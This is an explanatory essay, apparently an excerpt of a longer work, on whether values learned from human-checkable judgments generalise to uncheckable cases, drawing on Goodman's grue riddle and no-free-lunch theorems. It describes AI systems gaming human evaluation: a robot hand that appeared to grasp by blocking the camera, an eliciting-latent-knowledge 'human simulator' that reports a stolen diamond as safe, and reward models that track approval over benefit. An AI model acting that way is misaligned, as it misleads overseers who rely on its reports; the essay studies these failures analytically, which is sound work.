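# Do values learned from checkable judgments extend correctly to cases no one can check? Goodman's riddle and the limits of agreement

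## Learning values from judgments people can check

Value learning is the branch of AI research that studies how a machine could learn what people care about from examples and feedback, without anyone having to define it. The idea borrows from image recognition. Nobody can write a workable formal rule for spotting a cat in a video, but engineers can train a system on labelled pictures. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considered doing the same with outcomes that people have labelled good or bad. Developers now give most large language models some training of this general kind.

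People can reliably label only what they can judge. A system could reproduce every judgment that people can check and still value the wrong things in cases no one can check. This could happen even if every label were correct, so more careful labelling would not prevent it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Third, the main model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring replies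 more likely.

The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability of being chosen:

P(y₁ beats y₀ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₀ are the two replies, and r is the score. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that scores 1 point higher wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95%. Developers adjust r to make people's choices as probable as possible, which means minimising a loss, the sum of −log σ(winner's score − loser's score) over all the comparisons.

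This formula uses only differences between scores, so the comparisons never fix the absolute level of r. That is harmless, since adding 10 to every score changes no ranking. The loss also involves r only at the replies people compared, which matters much more because the last step of training applies r almost entirely to replies nobody has seen. The method's main attraction is that it can score replies people haven't judged. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out the approach as a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and counted it as an advantage that users need not give feedback on every action the system takes.

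RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check replaces the reward model, for example by testing whether a mathematical answer is correct. Automatic checks supply far more judgments, and cleaner ones, but only in domains where such checks exist.

### What counts as checkable

A *value function* is a rule that assigns a value, or a verdict of better or worse, to every case, including cases no one has judged. (In reinforcement learning textbooks, the phrase instead means the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onward.) A case is *checkable* if people can establish whether a value judgment about it is right by the standard they intend, and *uncheckable* if no available human rater can, even with help. A *verified judgment* is a value judgment on a checkable case that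 people have confirmed. The *extension* of a value function is the set of values or verdicts it assigns to all cases beyond those with verified judgments. The *intended extension* is the one that the people giving the judgments meant, or would endorse, if there is one.

Raters can disagree even about judgments that can be checked. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 practising US physicians compared four AI systems' answers to real clinical questions in blinded pairs. Two physicians who rated the same pair agreed 74.1% to 76.9% of the time, depending on which of five qualities, such as accuracy or completeness, they were judging. That is near the top of the 63% to 77% range that Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected from earlier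 RLHF projects. Even perfect agreement would have shown only what physicians think of an answer, and someone would still have to check whether a patient who followed it did better.

A judgment can be checkable even when no one understands the case. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, discusses a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao in which an AI produces a cancer treatment that passes a phase 3 trial, though no human understands how the AI found it. By the definition above, "this treatment helps patients like those in the trial" is still a checkable judgment, because the trial settles it. Conversely, a patient can understand every sentence of a piece of medical advice and still be unable to tell whether it is good.

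Which cases can be checked depends on the rater. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that non-specialists cannot reliably say whether health advice is clinically appropriate. A novice may go by tone or length, while a clinician asks whether the reply got the urgency right and whether its confidence fits the evidence. Most of these authors work at Forum AI, which builds evaluations out of expert judgment, so they have a stake in the conclusion. But the research they draw on also finds limits to expertise: expert intuition is trustworthy where a field has stable regularities and gives practitioners regular feedback, and it tends to break down on tasks such as long-range political forecasting. Hiring better raters therefore makes more cases checkable, but not all of them. Leike and colleagues listed several reasons why people cannot evaluate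 some outcomes unaided, including technical difficulty, complexity and delayed effects, such as those of a new gene in an ecosystem.

The choices used to train a reward model don't directly show when raters have moved from differences they can check to ones they can't. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a rater picking a reply as η + βΔ. Here Δ is the real difference in value (the one a rater would see after weighing everything relevant), β is how much of that difference the rater's attention picks up, and η is a bias towards, for instance, a familiar format. If η is zero, a difference of 0.1 that the rater fully notices (β = 1) gives the same log-odds as a difference of 2 that the rater barely notices (β = 0.05). In both cases the log-odds are 0.1, so the better reply wins about 52.5% of the time, and a standard reward model treats the pair as a near-tie.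 The number of labels needed to tell which reply is better grows as 1/(β²Δ²). For a given Δ, cutting β from 1 to 0.05 therefore multiplies that number by 400, and at β = 0 no number is enough. This is a stylised model of raters, and Xing's evidence for it is indirect. Votes on a public site for comparing chatbots contain cycles that no single score can represent, which uneven attention would produce, but so would other things.

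### Why the question arises now

In 2018, AI work that people could not check was mostly a forecast. By October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) could cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves the result.

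Most of this work is unchecked rather than uncheckable. Bodkin and colleagues attribute this to volume, which they expect to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. People can still estimate how much of the unchecked work is bad by closely examining a sample. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that do roughly this, in which staff must explain a selected piece of work to an independent auditor without AI help. But the audits do not require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, since that would exceed what the industry currently understands.

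Sampling does not help with work that a reviewer could not assess even with unlimited time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that AI systems will produce some research of this kind, particularly on AI safety, because it may rest on arguments that humans cannot evaluate. It also predicts that training will concentrate the systems' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Both predictions are based on argument rather than measurement. If they are even partly right, developers will rely on a model's values in the cases where they have no verified judgments to train on.

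### A medical adviser and three value functions

Suppose a company trains an AI medical adviser on good clinicians' comparisons between replies. The adviser might end up with one of these three value functions.

Function B, the one the company wants, ranks replies by how much they benefit the patient. Function A ranks replies by how strongly the raters would approve of them. Function G is an artificial function that matches B wherever raters can check and reverses B's ranking everywhere else, so G(c) = B(c) if case c is checkable, and G(c) = −B(c) if it is not.

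| Case, with the two replies to compare | Checkable? | B prefers | A prefers | G prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crushing chest pain: call an ambulance, or rest until tomorrow | Yes | Ambulance | Ambulance | Ambulance |
| 2. Painkiller for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin: paracetamol, or ibuprofen | Yes | Paracetamol | Paracetamol | Paracetamol |
| 3. Feverish toddler: a dose by body weight, or the adult dose | Yes | By weight | By weight | By weight |
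| 4. Rare disease, two thirty-year treatment plans: a familiar-looking one, or an odd-looking one that does more good | No | Odd-looking | Familiar | Familiar |
| 5. Two new drug combinations, too intricate for any reviewer: one that looks thorough and does more good, or one that looks careless and does less | No | Thorough | Thorough | Careless |

The example stipulates which reply is better in rows 4 and 5, but nobody at the company knows. Waiting thirty years would not settle row 4, because a patient's outcome on one plan does not show what would have happened to that patient on the other. Each row has only two replies, so no single row can distinguish all three functions, but the last two rows together can. B differs from A in row 4, A differs from G in row 5, and B differs from G in both.

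Of the two unwanted functions, G is a *patched rival*, built to copy the intended function on checkable cases and depart from it elsewhere. It follows the pattern of "grue", a predicate that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented to challenge theories of induction. A is a *natural rival*. It has no built-in switch, and it agrees with B on the checkable cases because competent raters approve of good advice when they can recognise it. This makes A harder to dismiss than G, which may seem too contrived for any real system to learn. Casper and colleagues point out that developers train reward models on human approval, not human benefit, so A is arguably the more literal reading of the data. They also describe an experiment in which behaviour that failed at the task looked successful to human raters. The raters watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand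 learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same to the raters as reaching for it.

The set-up favors B in one respect, because it assumes that the company trains only on verified judgments. Real raters also give opinions on cases like row 4, where they would choose the familiar-looking plan. Those choices would be evidence for A and against B.

### What would make training yield B?

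All three functions, B, A and G, give the same verdicts in rows 1 to 3. Matching verdicts don't guarantee equal losses, because the loss depends on the size of each lead. But if the functions also give the same scores in those rows, their losses are equal, and minimising the loss gives no reason to end up with one of them over the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes what a reward model infers as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

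More checkable rows would not change this. Soares retells an old machine-learning parable about a program that learned to find tanks hidden in photographs of woods. It did very well on pictures that its makers had held back from training, but failed on new ones. The makers had photographed the tanks on a cloudy day and the woods without tanks on a sunny day, and the program had learned to detect brightness. The held-back pictures could not expose the error because they came from the same two days. Similarly, a company that tests its adviser on fresh checkable cases cannot distinguish A from G. Leike and colleagues note that unlimited data "from the right distribution" would identify the correct reward function, given a large enough model. For the medical adviser, that distribution would have to include correct labels for rows 4 and 5, which nobody can supply.

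So if training does yield B, something other than the fit to verified judgments must be responsible. Whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the data equally well is called *inductive bias*. One source is the regulariser in the formula that Casper and colleagues give for fitting a reward model, a term added to the loss that does not depend on the feedback. Less visible sources include the design of the network and everything the model learned before it was trained on comparisons. Every learner that makes predictions about new cases has some such bias, and the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory make precise the sense in which data alone cannot replace it.

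The bias has to work in both the reward model and the main model. Even if the reward model computed B perfectly, the main model would have received B's scores only for the replies it produced during training. A system can learn to pursue the wrong goal even from entirely correct rewards, which Casper and colleagues list as a separate, fundamental problem.

Leike and colleagues hoped that a system competent at a broad range of real tasks might already have concepts close to the ones people want to teach, such as fairness or cooperation, so that a modest amount of feedback might be enough to identify them. But they worried that a system that does not share human inductive biases might solve its tasks in ways nobody wanted. Developers would then have to supply the right bias along with the data.

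## Goodman's riddle and its version for values

Nelson Goodman (1906–1998), whose predicate "grue" is the model for function G, wrote about induction, which means drawing conclusions about unobserved things from observed ones. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that nothing can guarantee such conclusions, and Goodman thought it pointless to keep looking for a guarantee. He wanted a rule that separates the inductive inferences people accept from those they reject. The obvious rule fails for a reason that Goodman first published in 1946 and presented as the "new riddle of induction" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

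### Green and grue

Only some generalisations gain support from their instances. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some reason to think that all copper does. But in an example of Goodman's from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think that every man in the room is one, although the two inferences have the same grammatical form. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved cases.

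He then invented a predicate that causes much more trouble. Pick some future time t, and let "examined" be short for "examined by someone before t". Then:

- a thing is *grue* if it is examined and green, or not examined and blue;
- a thing is *bleen* if it is examined and blue, or not examined and green.

An emerald can be grue without ever changing colour. A green emerald that a gemologist examined last year is grue and will still be grue after t. An emerald still in the ground at t is grue only if it is blue.

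Suppose every emerald examined so far has been green. Then every one has also been grue, because the two words apply to the same examined things. If instances support generalisations, these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the two generalisations imply different colours for the first emerald dug up after t.

Blue was an arbitrary choice. A predicate that used yellow instead would make the same stones support the prediction that the next emerald will be yellow. The subject of the sentence can be altered in the same way. Suppose an "emeraven" is anything that is either an examined emerald or an unexamined raven. Every examined emeraven has been green, so the rule supports "all emeravens are green", and therefore the conclusion that every unexamined raven is green. Goodman concluded that under such a rule, anything confirms anything.

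### Why the easy fixes fail

Most people's first objection to "grue" is that its definition refers to a particular time, but Goodman argued that we can't exclude it by banning hypotheses that refer to particular times, places or things. The sentence "all emeralds are grue" doesn't mention any. If the ban also covered every hypothesis equivalent to one that does, it would exclude all hypotheses, since "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green".

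The philosopher Rudolf Carnap suggested a more careful restriction in 1947: use only "purely qualitative" predicates, whose definitions mention no particular time or place. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, separates two replies that Goodman made to this. One is that people have no way to tell which predicates are purely qualitative, except by asking which ones behave well in inductions, and that is what the restriction was meant to explain. The other reply is more damaging, and it depends on a symmetry between two vocabularies:

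| Thing | Word in English | Word in a language built on grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| Examined, the colour of grass | green | grue |
| Examined, the colour of a clear sky | blue | bleen |
| Not examined, the colour of grass | green | bleen |
| Not examined, the colour of a clear sky | blue | grue |

An English speaker has to mention examination to explain "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" has to mention it to explain "green", which in that language means "grue if examined, bleen if not". The two definitions have the same form with the words exchanged. Whether a predicate's definition mentions examination therefore depends on the vocabulary a speaker starts from, and Goodman concluded that "qualitativeness is an entirely relative matter".

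An appeal to simplicity meets the same difficulty. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses a version of grue whose switch date is 1 January 2030. In the grue language, "all emeralds are green" becomes the clumsier "all emeralds are grue before 2030, and bleen afterwards". Aaronson responds that people who choose basic concepts "against the grain of the world" shouldn't be surprised when their predictions go wrong. That is a fair response for emeralds, because wrong predictions about them are eventually discovered.

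Goodman's own solution relied on entrenchment, roughly how often people have used a predicate in past predictions. Dorst points out that this sorts good inductions from bad ones but doesn't explain why the good ones deserve trust, which most philosophers also want to know. Goodman thought no further explanation was needed, because he held that a rule of induction is valid if it accurately describes the inductions people accept. The company with the medical adviser can't settle the matter this way. A rule that merely sorted value functions correctly would be enough for it, but it can compare the rule's results with accepted judgments only where people are able to judge.

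### Building the value version

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) had already applied Goodman's riddle to deep learning when discussing inputs that fool trained networks. It suggests that people find green things alike because recognising them helped our ancestors survive. A network has no such evolutionary history, so there is less reason to assume that it will group cases as we do.

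The riddle carries over to values in four steps.

1. Take the intended value function V, and suppose for simplicity that it gives each case a verdict of good or bad.
2. Divide the cases into C, the checkable ones, and U, the uncheckable ones.
3. Take any other value function W, however perverse.
4. Define a new function that gives V's verdict on every case in C and W's verdict on every case in U.

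Every verified judgment is about a case in C, so the new function fits every verified judgment that V fits, including future ones. If V is the adviser's function B and W is B with its verdicts reversed, the new function is G.

The number of possible extensions that fit the verified judgments doubles with each uncheckable case. Two uncheckable cases allow four extensions: both good, both bad, only the first good, or only the second good. With n uncheckable cases there are 2ⁿ, of which one is the intended extension. Twenty cases give 1,048,576 extensions, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. This count leaves open how likely a learner is to end up with any of them. But it does give the value version of "anything confirms anything", which is that for any uncheckable case and either verdict on it, some function fits all the verified judgments and gives that verdict.

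Requiring a value function to be consistent reduces the number of possible sets of verdicts but doesn't solve the problem. Four replies to one question make six pairs, which allow 64 sets of verdicts if each pair is judged independently. Only 24 of these rank the replies consistently. Consistency can also settle comparisons that people haven't checked directly. If people have verified that reply 1 beats reply 2 and that reply 2 beats reply 3, they can infer that reply 1 beats reply 3, but this means the comparison between 1 and 3 was also checkable.

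The grue vocabulary has a counterpart for values. Call a reply "grood" if it is checkable and good, or uncheckable and bad, and "bood" if it is checkable and bad, or uncheckable and good. For someone who starts from these words, "good" means "grood if checkable, bood if not". So a developer can't rule out G just by requiring a definition that doesn't switch between checkable and uncheckable cases.

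"Grood" is closer to Goodman's original than popular versions of the riddle suggest. Aaronson and Dorst both make the colour depend on a date, which makes grue look like a puzzle about the future. Goodman makes it depend on whether anyone has examined the thing, and his date is only the deadline for examining it. Warren, in *Counterfactuals and Grue*, drops the date and calls a thing grue if it is green and observed, or blue and unobserved. Replacing "observed" with "checkable" and the colours with verdicts gives "grood".

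The difference between "examined" and "checkable" matters because many checkable cases have not been checked yet. If a patched rival departed from B on every case outside the training data, the company could expose it with a single new question about a toddler's dose. Such a question could not expose G, which departs from B only where answers can't be verified.

### Emeralds can be dug up later

Observations made after the switch date can settle whether emeralds are green or grue. Warren considers a version with the switch set at 2020. Someone who believed all emeralds were grue in this sense would have expected any emerald first observed after that date to be blue, but would have found it green. A defender of grue can always choose a later date, but that version can also be tested once the date passes.

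The choice between B and G is harder to settle. *Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter from a book that applies debates about scientific evidence to ethics, calls theories empirically equivalent if they make the same predictions about everything observable. No new data can then favor one over the other. B and G are equivalent in this way with respect to verified judgments, so an adviser that follows G may never encounter an answer that shows it is wrong. Aaronson's remark about the grain of the world is little help here, because nobody finds out when the predictions fail.

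The line between checkable and uncheckable cases moves. The same chapter recounts how physicians once disagreed about whether cholera was contagious, hereditary or the result of inhaling decomposing matter, and could not settle the question from their data until the bacterium was discovered. That discovery made advice to a family in a cholera district easier to check. Checks would then catch a medical adviser with a patch at the old boundary, but not one with a patch at the new boundary. Some cases, like the choice between the two thirty-year treatment plans, may never become checkable. And a company that releases its adviser this year needs the adviser's values to extend correctly now, whatever medicine later discovers.

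### Rivals without a switch

Even if G is too contrived for any real system to learn, that doesn't rule out the natural rival, A. "What raters approve of" is an ordinary phrase that people regularly use in successful predictions.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give a detailed example of such a rival in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a sequence of actions. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the picture looked fine while the diamond was gone. To detect such cases, the developers add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly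 about complicated ones.

Two reporters would pass this training perfectly. The "direct translator" takes what the predictor has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reading the list of actions, and reports that. On the training questions people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The human simulator follows the same procedure here as in training, and its answers are wrong because the people it imitates would be wrong.

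The example concerns factual reports, but it closely matches the medical adviser example. The direct translator corresponds to B and the human simulator to A. Christiano and colleagues also note that if a person mislabels even one training question, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces the mistake.

Researchers outside AI have faced the same problem. *Underdetermination in Science* describes an experiment in which hungry chimpanzees begged from a trainer who faced them and not from one who had turned away. The chimpanzees may have understood that the trainer had to see them, or they may have learned that trainers who face them tend to hand over food. Both explanations fit what the chimpanzees did, and neither is gerrymandered.

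The philosopher of science P. Kyle Stanford makes a related argument about scientific theories. Stanford holds that recipes for constructing an equivalent rival to any theory only bring back old sceptical puzzles, and that the more serious worry is alternatives nobody has thought of yet that the existing evidence supports equally well. Applied to values, this suggests spending less effort on G than on functions like A, and worrying most about natural rivals that no developer has imagined. People can at least design tests for A, because it has already been identified.

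Goodman's symmetry also applies to the distinction between patched and natural rivals. A can be described with a switch too, as "benefit where raters can check, approval where they can't", and in a vocabulary built around that description, A would look patched. For a trained system, the useful question is whether it applies one procedure to every case or first detects whether people could check. We can't settle this from English descriptions or from the system's answers to checkable questions.

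### Norton's argument from symmetry

Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that Goodman's symmetry defeats itself. Norton accepts that any pattern can continue in many ways, which philosophers knew well before Goodman. Goodman added the claim that the symmetry between grue and green prevents any account of induction from preferring green. Norton's answer depends on how far that symmetry extends.

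The symmetry usually doesn't extend far beyond the definitions. Norton imagines emeralds shaped like left and right hands, and calls an emerald "reft-handed" if it is examined and right-handed, or unexamined and left-handed. These definitions are as symmetrical as Goodman's. But a glove that fits one right-handed emerald also fits the others, while no glove fits both an examined reft-handed emerald and an unexamined one. These facts about gloves lie outside the definitions and break the symmetry. For colour, the relevant fact is that gems of one type generally share their physical properties but don't consistently share grue-like ones.

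To keep the symmetry perfect, we would have to remove all such facts. Norton does this by putting each emerald in a separate space, so that no glove can travel between them. There is then no fact about whether two emeralds have the same handedness, and "all emeralds are right-handed" and "all emeralds are reft-handed" are the same claim. Similarly, rewriting all of science in grue-like terms would give the same science in a different notation, much as lengths in inches and in centimetres describe the same objects. Norton sees no reason why inductive rules should favour one notation over another.

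That second half of the argument doesn't carry over to values. Adding 10 to every score of a reward model is a purely notational change, but B and G can lead to different actions. Given the two intricate drug combinations, an adviser following B recommends one and an adviser following G recommends the other, so the patient takes different pills. Redescribing the pills in terms of "grood" and "bood" would not turn one recommendation into the other.

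The first half carries over in part. How much a drug combination helps a patient does not normally depend on whether a reviewer can follow how it works. This counts against G in the way that the constancy of gems counts against grue. Norton admits that people must have learned about that constancy through further inductions in gemology and chemistry. Gemologists, however, have had many chances to predict a stone's colour and then look at it. The nearest equivalent for values is a case that people once couldn't check and now can. Such cases are some evidence, but they are the uncheckable cases that were easiest to make checkable.

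Even if Norton's argument succeeds completely, developers still have most of their problem. Norton disputes only what was new in the riddle and leaves open the old problem of whether any account of induction can pick the right continuation. Training on verified judgments faces that old problem whether or not grue adds anything to it. Norton also grants that projecting every predicate that fits the instances, with no further restriction, fails. A learner that relied on fit alone would fail in the same way.

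### If no one could have checked

Another family of replies, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Jackson in 1975, is based on what observed things would have been like if no one had observed them. Take a green emerald that someone has observed. If no one had observed it, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. Because the emerald's grueness, unlike its colour, depends on its having been observed, it is risky to project grueness from observed emeralds to unobserved ones.

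Applied to the medical adviser, the counterfactual in this reply separates benefit from the natural rival as well as from the patched one. Paracetamol is a better choice than ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. If no one had been able to discover this, paracetamol would still have been better for the patient, and B would still have preferred it. G would have switched to ibuprofen. A might well have switched too, since raters who knew nothing of the danger could have liked ibuprofen more.

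The standard objection is that a believer in grue can assert the opposite counterfactual, that this emerald would have been blue if no one had observed it. Warren gives two answers, depending on what the believer means. If the words have their usual meaning, the believer must hold that looking at a stone affects its colour, and everything people know about physics and chemistry is evidence against that. If the believer is instead using a strange standard of similarity to decide what would have happened, they are talking in a different way that leads to false predictions about emeralds.

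Only the answer from physics and chemistry helps much with values. Bleeding doesn't depend on whether reviewers can detect its cause, and physiology supports this as firmly as optics supports the claim about colour. No one can expose a false prediction in a case that no one can check. Some value questions also go beyond physiology, such as whether a few extra years of life are worth decades of side effects. There, "it would be just as good if nobody could check" is a moral claim, which is often but not always plausible. A patient may have good reason to prefer a treatment that doctors can monitor and correct, so the intended function might rank some options lower because no one can check them. A rule that checkability must never matter would exclude that function along with G.

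Knowing these counterfactuals also doesn't ensure that a system will act on them. The theories that Warren surveys differ on whether a person must know the counterfactual, merely believe it, or only be in a world where it is true. None of these conditions would be enough for the adviser, because a system could know that paracetamol would have been safer even if nobody had found out, and still rank replies by approval. The counterfactual distinguishes benefit from approval, but it doesn't establish which of the two the system was supposed to learn from the clinicians' labels.

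The company faces the same issue with its test results. Suppose the adviser has given good advice in every case that clinicians could check. By Jackson's reasoning, the company may project "gives good advice" to the remaining cases only if the adviser would have advised just as well had no one been able to check. The corresponding claim about emeralds follows from what people know about stones, but the claim about the adviser depends on whether training produced B or A, which the company does not yet know.

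## What the no-free-lunch theorems show about unchecked cases

The no-free-lunch theorems limit how much a better learning algorithm can help pick out the intended value function when many fit the verified judgments. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the versions for learning from labelled examples in the 1990s. These theorems concern *off-training-set error*, a learner's error rate on cases absent from its training data. Wolpert explains this measure again in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

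Suppose every case in a finite set is either good or bad, and a learner is trained on some of the cases but not all. Its error rate on the remaining cases, averaged with equal weight over every possible labelling of the full set, is 1/2. This holds for any learner and any such training set. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a version for any number of labels, in which k possible labels give an average error of (k − 1)/k. In both versions, random guessing has the same average error.

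### Eight treatment plans

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the proof with eight kinds of oatmeal, which differ in temperature, colour and smell and are either tasty or not. The same proof works for value judgments. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe a treatment plan:

| Plan | Do the benefits take decades? | Is it too intricate for reviewers to follow? | Does it clash with the patient's other drugs? | Verified judgment |
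|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Good |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Bad |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Good |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Bad |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Good |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Bad |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Reviewers can check a slow plan if they can follow how it works, and an intricate plan if a trial soon shows its effects. They can't check plans 7 and 8, which are both slow and intricate. Four extensions remain, and the table below gives the off-training-set error of three learners under each.

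| True verdicts on plans 7 and 8 | Learner that continues the pattern (good, bad) | Learner that reverses it (bad, good) | Learner that calls both good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Good, good | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bad, bad | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Bad, good | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Any other learner must also give one of the four pairs of verdicts, so it too scores 0 on one extension, 1/2 on two others and 1 on the fourth, an average of 1/2. The six verified judgments do not affect these scores. There are 64 possible sets of verdicts on plans 1 to 6, and each leaves four extensions, so the average over all 256 labellings is also 1/2.

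Good results become rarer as the number of unjudged cases grows. With 20 such cases, any given learner gets at least 15 right on only about 2% of the extensions, and at least 15 wrong on another 2%.

The learner that reverses the pattern behaves like function G. The theorem implies that it does as well on average as the learner nearly everybody would choose, which is a reason to be suspicious of the average.

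### The average assumes that nothing can be learned

If every labelling gets equal weight, each verdict is like a separate toss of a fair coin. The first six verdicts then carry no information about the seventh, so the chance that plan 7 is good is still 1/2. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), by Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf, identifies this equal weighting as the crucial step in the argument. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the weighting is strange, since someone who reasoned this way after a thousand years of blue skies would think a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

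Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a 1995 criticism that the uniform average describes a universe where learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly there. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers another weighting has to justify it, and that for every weighting that favours one learner over a second, another favours the second. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only replaces a uniform average over labellings with one over weightings, which needs justification just as much.

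They therefore replace it with a weaker claim that requires no weighting. No learner that works from data alone does well in every situation where some other such learner would do well. For example, if plan 7 is bad and plan 8 is good, the pattern-continuing learner fails and the reversing learner succeeds. So every learner of this kind has an inductive bias that is wrong for some situations another learner could have handled.

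Wolpert's paper expresses the same dependence on bias as a formula, which is easy to follow for a single case. Suppose a learner calls plan 7 good with probability q, and that, given the six verdicts, the plan really is good with probability p. Its chance of being right is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If p is 1/2, the learner's expected accuracy is 1/2 for every q, which is the no-free-lunch result. If p is 0.9, a learner that always answers "good" is right 90% of the time, and one that always answers "bad" is right 10% of the time. The learner needs a q that suits p, and the six verdicts alone don't determine p.

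### Justification relative to a model

Many standard algorithms need more than data. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe them, they take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which in the simplest setting is a set of candidate functions that the user chooses. Empirical risk minimisation, probably the most standard method, returns whichever candidate makes the fewest errors on the training data. For n training cases and a finite set of N candidates, the expected error rate of the function it returns exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

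√(ln N / 2n)

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 judgments, that is about 1.9 percentage points. An algorithm that returned the candidate with the most training errors would instead approach the worst candidate. This is a good reason to prefer the first algorithm, whatever model the user supplies.

Someone still has to justify the model. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where counting returns to 0 after 18. An unknown function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The functions x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both fit these observations, but the first predicts that 0 maps to 0 and the second predicts that 0 maps to 9. A learner with fewer candidate functions is less likely to fit its training data by luck, which favors small sets of candidates. But x belongs to the set of 361 straight lines, and the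 other function belongs to the set of 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x². Because the sets are the same size, learning theory gives the same guarantee for both and no reason to choose one over the other.

The medical adviser also has a problem with ties, because B, A and G all fit the verified judgments. If the model contains all three, empirical risk minimisation chooses among them by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, and the bound holds whichever it chooses. Leaving A and G out of the model would solve this, but large neural networks can represent a huge range of functions, and no one gives them an explicit list of candidates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that deep learning makes it hard to separate the method from the model.

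### Guarantees that stop at the sampled cases

The bound also assumes that training and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, a standard assumption in probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the main mathematical framework for such guarantees. It limits the error rate only over that distribution. The tank detector in Soares's parable did well on its training distribution and failed outside it. The adviser's verified judgments are all about checkable cases, so their distribution gives uncheckable cases a probability of zero. A function that is wrong about every uncheckable case can still have an error rate of zero over that distribution.

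Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, try to widen the guarantee by sampling requirements as well as cases. Each requirement has its own loss, distribution of cases and maximum acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to imitate human drivers on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare hazards. An evaluator then tests the finished system on freshly drawn requirements. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1 and the evaluator tests 600 requirements with 35 examples each. By their formula, a system that exceeds the maximum loss by more than 0.1 on more than 1% of all requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing every test.

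That is an improvement for requirements people can score, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that all their guarantees are relative to the distribution of requirements someone has chosen. A company could add "prefers the better of two thirty-year treatment plans" to the list, but it would need labels that nobody can supply to score the adviser on it.

Research on domain adaptation studies systems that are trained on one distribution and used on another. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports impossibility theorems showing that, for some problems, no amount of labelled training data makes up for having no sample of the new cases, even if the correct labelling rule is the same in both distributions. The company can get such a sample by collecting uncheckable cases without labels. A common method then weights each training case by its frequency in use divided by its frequency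 in training, so a type of case that is twice as common in use counts double. But weighting cannot add a type that never appears in training. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that a variety of methods fail unless the new cases fall within the range of the labelled ones.

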